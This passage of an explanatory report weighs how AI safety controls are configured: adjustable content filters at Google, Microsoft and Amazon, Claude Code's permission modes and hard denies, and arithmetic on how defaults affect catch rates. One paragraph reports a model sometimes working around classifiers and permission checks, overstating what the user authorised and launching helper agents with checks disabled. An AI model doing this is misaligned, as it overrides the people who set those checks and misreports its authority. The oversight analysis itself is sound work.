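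A provider can avoid some of this by giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when a user can receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, works this way. Customers on the Enterprise plan can use it without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They choose a repository, a Mythos model looks for flaws, and a person must approve each suggested fix. Such a tool would suit the engineer's original request, which was to find easy security improvements in his own product. It would not suit Hugging Face's investigation, because the staff needed to ask their own questions about an unusual attack.

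### Filters that business customers can adjust

Large cloud companies let business customers set some thresholds. In 2025, Google let developers using its Gemini models choose how likely harm had to be before a filter blocked something, with separate settings for categories such as harassment and dangerous content. Developers could turn these filters off, but not core protections such as those for child safety. Microsoft's Azure let customers choose how severe content had to be before a filter blocked it, and required approval before they could turn the filters off. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails were optional, and customers could set the strength for each category from "none" to "high".

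Filters based on likelihood make different mistakes from those based on severity. A filter that blocks only when harm is very likely may let through an ambiguous request that could do great damage, while one based on severity may block a crime novelist's violent but obviously fictional scene. The labels are also hard to compare across companies, as Unit 42 found wide gaps between the three platforms it tested at their strictest settings.

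The developer of an app usually adjusts these filters, not the person typing into it. That has advantages, because the maker of a children's homework app knows more about its users than Google does. But the developer may hear many complaints about wrong blocks and never learn about the harm a filter missed, which would favour loosening the filter. Botzer and colleagues also found that people tend to adjust thresholds too little. A sensible arrangement would let developers adjust a filter within limits and show them both kinds of error at each setting.

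### Who controls an action gate

Claude Code has several levels of control, and Anthropic describes how they fit together.

| Control | Who sets it | How a developer can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Anthropic, the user or the employer | Switch to another mode |
| Setting aside broad allow-rules in auto mode | Anthropic | Leave auto mode, and the rules apply again |
| "Hard denies", which the classifier should never approve | Anthropic, and employers can add more | Leave auto mode or run the command by hand |

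Hard denies are a strong defence against an agent that has misunderstood its task or is following an attacker's instructions, because in auto mode even a clear request from the user should not override them. An employer that wants these rules to bind its staff would also need to restrict the other modes and the developers' own access to sensitive systems.

Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. A bank might do this so that a person checks every command. But if developers respond by approving prompts without reading them or by using bypass mode, the bank will have less protection than before. The administrator may never see this happen, so they should check afterwards how much work runs in each mode.

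The agent itself occasionally bypasses a guardrail. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks disabled. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Even so, the agent should not be able to change a setting that turns off a guardrail.

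### Why the default may matter more than accuracy

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. It also stopped charging those users for running the classifier, which removed one reason to avoid auto mode. In late October it began extending the default to most of its other apps on those plans. Users who had already chosen another default might get one message asking whether they wanted to switch.

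Many people keep the default, so changing it can affect far more activity than slightly improving the classifier. Suppose that out of 100 equally risky sessions, 25 run in bypass mode, 65 use manual approval and 10 use auto mode. Suppose also that auto mode catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study of paid testers. Auto mode and manual approval would together catch about 18% of the dangerous commands across all 100 sessions.

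| | Auto mode catches 89% | Auto mode catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions in auto mode, 65 manual, 25 bypass | 18% | 18% |
| 70 sessions in auto mode, 5 manual, 25 bypass | 63% | 67% |

Making the classifier more accurate adds less than one percentage point when few people use it. Moving 60 manual sessions to auto mode adds 45 points. After that, the same gain in accuracy adds about four points, so accuracy matters more once the gate is the default.

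The split between manual and auto mode is hypothetical, and working developers may catch more than the paid testers did. If people reviewing by hand caught 60% of dangerous commands, changing the default would raise the overall share caught from 48% to 65%, which is still a large gain, though much smaller than the one calculated from the testers' catch rate.

The gain also depends on the kind of danger. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make agents do serious harm. Against Anthropic's three latest models at the time, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded in bypass mode and none succeeded in auto mode, so the gate had few successful attacks to prevent. The default probably helps more with the agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files.

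A new default does not directly affect the 25 sessions in bypass mode, whose users have already chosen to avoid prompts. Some of these users may return if the gate rarely interrupts them. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. In the example, every ten sessions that switched from bypass mode to auto mode would add about nine percentage points of protection, more than twice the gain from improving the classifier from 89% to 95%.
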